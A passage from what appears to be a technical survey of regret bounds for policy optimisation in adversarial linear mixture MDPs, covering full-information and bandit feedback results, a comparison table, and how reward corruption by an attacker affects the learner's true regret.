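*Near-optimal Policy Optimization Algorithms for Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) removed a factor of √H from the regret bound. Its algorithm, POWERS, weights each observation by the inverse of its estimated variance, as UCRL-VTR⁺ does. Its regret is of order d√(H³K) when d is at least H and log A and there are at least d³H³ steps, which matches the paper's lower bound. UCRL-VTR⁺ has the same rate for fixed rewards, so with full information, the adversary doesn't make the problem harder, up to logarithmic factors.

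POWERS had lower regret than OPPO in an experiment with d = 5, 20 steps per episode and 1,000 episodes. But the reward was always 1 in one goal state and 0 elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't test how either algorithm handles changing rewards.

Both algorithms need more memory than UCRL-VTR, because the current policy depends on the sum of all past Q-estimates. The learner must either update its policy in every state after every episode or store all the estimates and add them up whenever it reaches a state. In the second case the computation grows with K².

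Later work extends this approach. *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) removes the powers of H from the regret bound for environments where each reward is at most 1/H. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) treats constrained problems, in which the learner must also keep a second cumulative quantity within a limit. It uses one variance-weighted regression on the values for the reward and another on the values for the constraint.

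### Seeing only the rewards received

With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the rewards for the actions it took, so it can't compute Qᵏ directly. Instead, it usually works with losses, such as 1 minus the reward, and divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and action. If the learner visits that pair in 10% of episodes and the loss is 0.5, the estimate is 5 in those episodes and 0 in the others, so it averages 0.5.

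*Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) points out that the probability of a visit depends on the unknown transitions, which value-targeted regression doesn't estimate well enough. Value-targeted regression ensures only that the model predicts the right expected values. In the sandbar river, the model in which every swim ends on the sandbar can predict the right expected value, but it gives the far bank a probability of 0, although 35% of swims end there.

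Li and colleagues therefore fit the model to the next state itself, coded as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the state reached. Because exactly one entry is 1, the errors in the list depend on each other, and the usual ellipsoid theorem doesn't apply. *Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Zhao et al., 2023), which gave the first algorithm for this problem, avoided the difficulty by using only one entry of each list, the one with the most uncertain probability. Li and colleagues use all the entries, with a concentration bound from research on which products a shop should offer, where each customer also picks at most one.

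Li and colleagues estimate each loss by dividing the observed loss by the largest visiting probability that any plausible model allows, plus a small constant. This underestimates the losses, which encourages exploration. They then apply mirror descent to the visiting probabilities of all states and actions together, which requires solving a constrained optimisation problem in every episode.

*Policy Optimization for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Cheng, Zhao and Li, 2026) replaced this with separate updates in each state, like OPPO's, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of H. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) removed this factor. Earlier proofs had bounded the effect of each state's update separately and so counted the same later losses many times.

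Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm gives each state a value slightly below its average loss. For two equally likely actions with losses of 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 1, the value is 0.38 instead of 0.5. With these values, the separate updates solve a single problem over all visiting probabilities, so the proof can treat the updates jointly.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. S is the number of states. In the bandit-feedback rows, each state can occur at only one step of an episode.

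| Result | Feedback | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OPPO | full information | d√(H⁴K) |
| POWERS | full information | d√(H³K) |
| Lower bound (2021) | full information | d√(H³K) |
| Zhao et al. | bandit | dS²√K + √(HSAK) |
| Li and colleagues | bandit | d√(HS³K) + √(HSAK) |
| Cheng and colleagues | bandit | d√(H³S³K) + √(H³SAK) |
| Li and Tsuchiya | bandit | d√(HS³K) + √(HSAK) |
| Lower bound (2023) | bandit | dH√K + √(HSAK) |

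With bandit feedback, the upper bounds still contain a power of S multiplied by d, which defeats much of the purpose of a linear model. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) notes the same limitation and reports that, for linear MDPs, the best regret of efficient algorithms with bandit feedback fell from K^(14/15) in 2021 to K^(3/4) in 2024, before its own algorithm reached the optimal rate.

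For finite MDPs without linear structure, *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, November 2026) closed the corresponding gap. Its algorithm has regret of order H√(SAK), and no learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even with full information. Earlier methods used the width of a confidence set to bound the effect of errors in the visiting probabilities. The new algorithm estimates the resulting loss from data and includes it in the objective it minimises.

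For 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound's leading term exceeds a lower-order term only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *B²OMD* (2026) also gives a near-optimal bound for finite MDPs. Neither result covers linear mixtures.

### From reported rewards to true ones

A learner that copes with any sequence of rewards can still be poisoned, because its guarantee covers only the rewards it observes. If an attacker shows OPPO the false far-bank reward of 0.2 in every episode, a small regret on the reported rewards means that the learner nearly always rests on the near bank, which is what the attacker wants.

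To compare the two kinds of regret, let V̂ₖ(π) be the value of policy π under the reported rewards of episode k. Suppose it differs from the true value Vₖ(π) by at most cₖ for every policy, and let C = Σ cₖ. If π\* is the best policy under the true rewards, then

Σ [Vₖ(π\*) − Vₖ(πₖ)] = Σ [V̂ₖ(π\*) − V̂ₖ(πₖ)] + Σ [Vₖ(π\*) − V̂ₖ(π\*)] + Σ [V̂ₖ(πₖ) − Vₖ(πₖ)].

The first sum on the right is at most the regret on the reported rewards, because no fixed policy does better on those rewards than the one that defines that regret. The second and third sums are at most C each. Therefore

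regret on true rewards ≤ regret on reported rewards + 2C.

The factor 2 is necessary. If two actions truly earn 0.6 and 0.4 and the attacker reports 0.5 for both, C grows by 0.1 per round. A learner that always picks the worse action has no regret under the reported rewards, but its true regret grows by 0.2 per round.

This C can be far larger than what the attacker pays, because it also covers policies the learner doesn't follow. In the river log of 1,000 episodes, the attacker paid 48, but the false reward lowers the value of swimming first by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in every episode, so C is 480. The regret on the reported rewards is 20, which gives a bound of 20 + 960 = 980, still more than the 680 that the best policy earns in total. (The earlier figure of 1,620 used the change in the reward, 0.8, instead of the change in value.)

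In the exact equation, the three sums for this log are −180, 480 and −48, which add up to the true regret of 252. The damage comes from the 480, which is the apparent loss in value of the best policy. It grows by 0.48 per episode even after the learner has stopped swimming and the attacker has stopped altering the rewards the learner receives.

A regret bound can also be much smaller for the rewards the learner sees than for the true rewards. Tiancheng Jin and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in finite MDPs, regret on the rewards the learner sees is at most of order √K, however large the corruption. Wei and colleagues restate this bound for the true rewards, with an additional term C.

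With full information, the conversion gives POWERS regret of order d√(H³K) + 2C on the true rewards. This is useful against short attacks. If the attacker falsifies the far bank in only 25 of the 1,000 episodes, C is 12 and the attack adds at most 24 to the regret bound. POWERS doesn't need C as an input, but the bound holds only if the attacker chooses each episode's reward function before the episode begins.
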